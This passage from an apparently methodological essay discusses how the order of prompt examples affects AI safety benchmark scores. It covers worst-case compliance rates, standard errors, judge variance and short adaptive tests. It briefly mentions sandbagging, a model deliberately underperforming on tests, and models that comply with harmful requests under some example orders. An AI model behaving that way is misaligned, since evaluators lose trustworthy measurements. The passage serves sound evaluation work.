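- for comparisons, the difference between the models under each order

An average may be the wrong summary for a test of harmful compliance. If a model refuses reliably under nine orders and fails under the tenth, the tenth matters most to someone worried about misuse. The International Network suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessment, which here would mean reporting the highest compliance rate along with the average. The evaluator should first rerun the order that produced the highest rate on new requests, to avoid the best-of-many bias. It also makes sense to test a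 few deliberately arranged orders and report them separately, since random shuffling would almost never have produced the extremes that Dai and Patel found.

Publishing every prompt from such a test could help people misuse models. An evaluator can instead share the file privately with other evaluators and publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if the file does. The scores for each order are usually safe to publish, and they give the noise floor that an evaluator needs when testing for sandbagging.

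### The objection of cost

Running a large test ten times is expensive, and the network's guidance says that outside evaluators often have limited resources, but not which practices they should prioritize. Testing several example orders doesn't have to take more runs, though. In the worked example, using ten orders with 1,000 questions each, instead of one order for all 10,000, cuts the standard error from 2.05 points to 0.78 with the same number of runs.

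This design also lets evaluators estimate the size of the order effect. If order made no difference, the averages for the ten groups of questions should have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points from question sampling alone. If order had a lasting effect of two points, the standard deviation should be about 2.5. Dividing the measured standard deviation by the square root of ten gives the standard error of the whole score, with no separate estimate for order needed.

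Running all 10,000 questions under all ten orders would take 100,000 runs. If two orders disagree on 20% of the questions, as in the flipping example, the standard error would fall only from 0.78 to 0.72 points. The extra runs are worthwhile for finding out which answers flip, but a sample of a few hundred questions would usually be enough for that.

Using a new random order for every question gives an even smaller standard error, 0.46 points. But the evaluator then can't tell how much the score varies between orders, because no order is used for more than one question. The test may also cost more per run, since a server can often reuse its processing of an opening that many prompts share. Using ten orders keeps most of the saving from this reuse.

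Testing more orders also leaves less of the budget for other improvements, such as adding questions. On a sample of MMLU questions, Messing found that four prompt wordings scored between 83.9% and 85.3%, and that differences between questions accounted for most of the error. The best plan was to use all the available questions before adding prompt wordings. This fits the table of standard errors, where using more orders reduces the error much less for a 500-question test than for a 10,000-question one.

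In a safety benchmark, the choice of judge can matter more than the wording of the judge's instructions. Messing had three models judge 141 stored responses from the AILuminate benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average, and disagreement between judges on particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Because the responses were fixed, the experiment couldn't measure how the tested models' behaviour changes with their own prompts. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single judge and prompt. The largest design he considered cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%.

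Shorter tests could free up some of the budget for testing more orders. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items, each chosen based on the model's answers so far, could estimate its full score on several safety benchmarks. This reduced the testing required by 97 to 99%. With tests that short, an evaluator could run ten orders using about 100 items in total, fewer than the 296 in their HarmBench set.

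However, the most informative items are those the model has about an even chance of passing, and their results are also the most likely to change when the examples are reordered. It is unknown how accurate the short tests would be under different orders. Testing several orders is therefore probably more important for an evaluator who uses a short test with examples in the prompt than for one who runs the full benchmark.

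For a large test, a small trial can settle whether order deserves further attention. Five orders on 200 questions take 1,000 runs, a tenth as many as the worked example. If two orders disagree on 20% of the questions, flipping alone would produce a spread of about 2.2 points, so a trial this small can detect a collapse under one order but not a lasting effect of one or two points. If no order causes a collapse, splitting the main test between ten orders will detect the smaller effects without additional runs.
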